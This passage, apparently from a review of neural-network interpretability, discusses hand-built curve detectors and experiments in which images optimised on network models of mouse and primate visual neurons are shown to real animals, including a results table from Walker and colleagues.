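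Voss and colleagues connect layers that are further apart by multiplying the weights together and ignoring the nonlinear steps, which can hide a real influence. For example, some boundary detectors respond to fine texture on either side of a boundary. The same texture raises the activation in one case and lowers it in the other, so the multiplied weights cancel.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used what they had learned from the weights to build curve detectors by hand. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they report that these artificial detectors approximate the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test because building a working copy requires a fairly complete description. The comparison used drawn curves, so it does not show that the copies would match the originals on photographs.

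Curves are also unusually easy to study because a few numbers describe them and a program can draw them. A channel for fur can't be tested systematically in this way. Cammarata and colleagues say they understood the basics of the curve channels at first glance, from optimised images and dataset examples. The human experiments suggest that first impressions of other channels are less reliable.

### Testing optimised images on living neurons

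Researchers cannot compute the gradient of a living neuron's response with respect to an image. They can instead train a convolutional network to imitate the neuron, optimise an image to excite the model, and show that image to the animal. This tests the model's prediction that the image will excite the neuron, because a noise pattern that exploits a quirk of the model should not excite the real neuron.

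Walker and colleagues did this with five awake mice. On the first day, they showed each mouse 5,100 natural images for half a second each, repeating 100 of them ten times, and recorded more than 2,000 neurons in its primary visual cortex. They then trained a network with three shared convolutional layers and a separate output for each neuron, which also accounted for the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed. Averaged over all neurons, the network's accuracy was 77.8% of the maximum that the variability of the recordings allowed.

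Overnight, the researchers optimised an image for each of 150 neurons per mouse. They started from noise, averaged the gradient over four separately trained copies of the network, and reduced high frequencies by blurring the image and filtering the gradient. On the following days, they showed these images to the same neurons, which they found again using three-dimensional scans of the tissue.

The receptive field entered the experiment in several ways:

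- Before recording, the researchers flashed dark dots about 5 degrees wide in a 10-by-10 grid to find the region that excited the recorded patch of cortex. They moved the monitor to centre this region, to within about 2.5 degrees, so that an optimised image would fall on the same part of the visual field each day.
- The model learned a separate location for each neuron and shifted all the locations with the mouse's gaze.
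- The mask around each optimised image, described above, determined how much of a photograph to show for comparison. Any difference in response then came from the pattern and not from its size or place.

The researchers describe matching average brightness and contrast for every type of image in the table except the unmasked photographs. The linear image comes from optimising on a model without nonlinear steps. Walker and colleagues call this image the "receptive field", so in their paper the term means a pattern rather than a region. A Gabor is a striped patch that fades towards its edges, and it is the textbook stimulus for this part of the brain.

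| Compared with the optimised image | Neurons tested | Responded more to the optimised image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear image | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best masked photograph | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, unmasked | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The optimised images therefore produced stronger responses in most comparisons, including those with real photographs. About a third of the neurons responded significantly more to the optimised image than to the masked photograph. Eleven responded significantly more to the photograph, while chance alone would produce about four such neurons, so the model did not find the best image for every cell.

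Three features of the design affect how far these figures generalise. Walker and colleagues chose the neurons for which the nonlinear model had the largest advantage, from among those that both models predicted well. This selection favours the optimised images over the linear ones. The comparisons with Gabors and photographs come from a single mouse. The researchers also used the model to choose the best photograph from only 5,000, and a larger collection might have narrowed the gap.

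The model's predictions suggest that few photographs produce a response close to that of the optimised image. On average, only 1.6% of the 5,000 masked photographs (80 images) reached half the predicted response to the optimised image, and 0.04% (two images) reached three quarters. Even so, the best photographs closely resembled the optimised images, which showed corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. This resemblance makes it less likely that the patterns are artefacts of the optimisation.

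An image that excites a neuron strongly can be a poor summary of its behaviour. Walker and colleagues used each optimised image as a linear filter to predict the neuron's responses to 100 test photographs. The linear images predicted these responses better, although they excited the neurons less.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, applied a similar method to V4 in primates. Their synthesised images made targeted sites fire above naturally occurring levels. They also tried to control whole populations of sites independently, and describe the results as unprecedented but not yet perfect. If two sites have overlapping receptive fields, an image can activate one without the other only through its pattern, so success would show that the model had captured more than receptive-field location.

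In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019), Ponce and colleagues used a neuron's recorded responses, rather than a model of the neuron, to guide a search through images produced by a generator. This avoids errors from modelling the neuron, but the search can find only patterns that the generator can produce.
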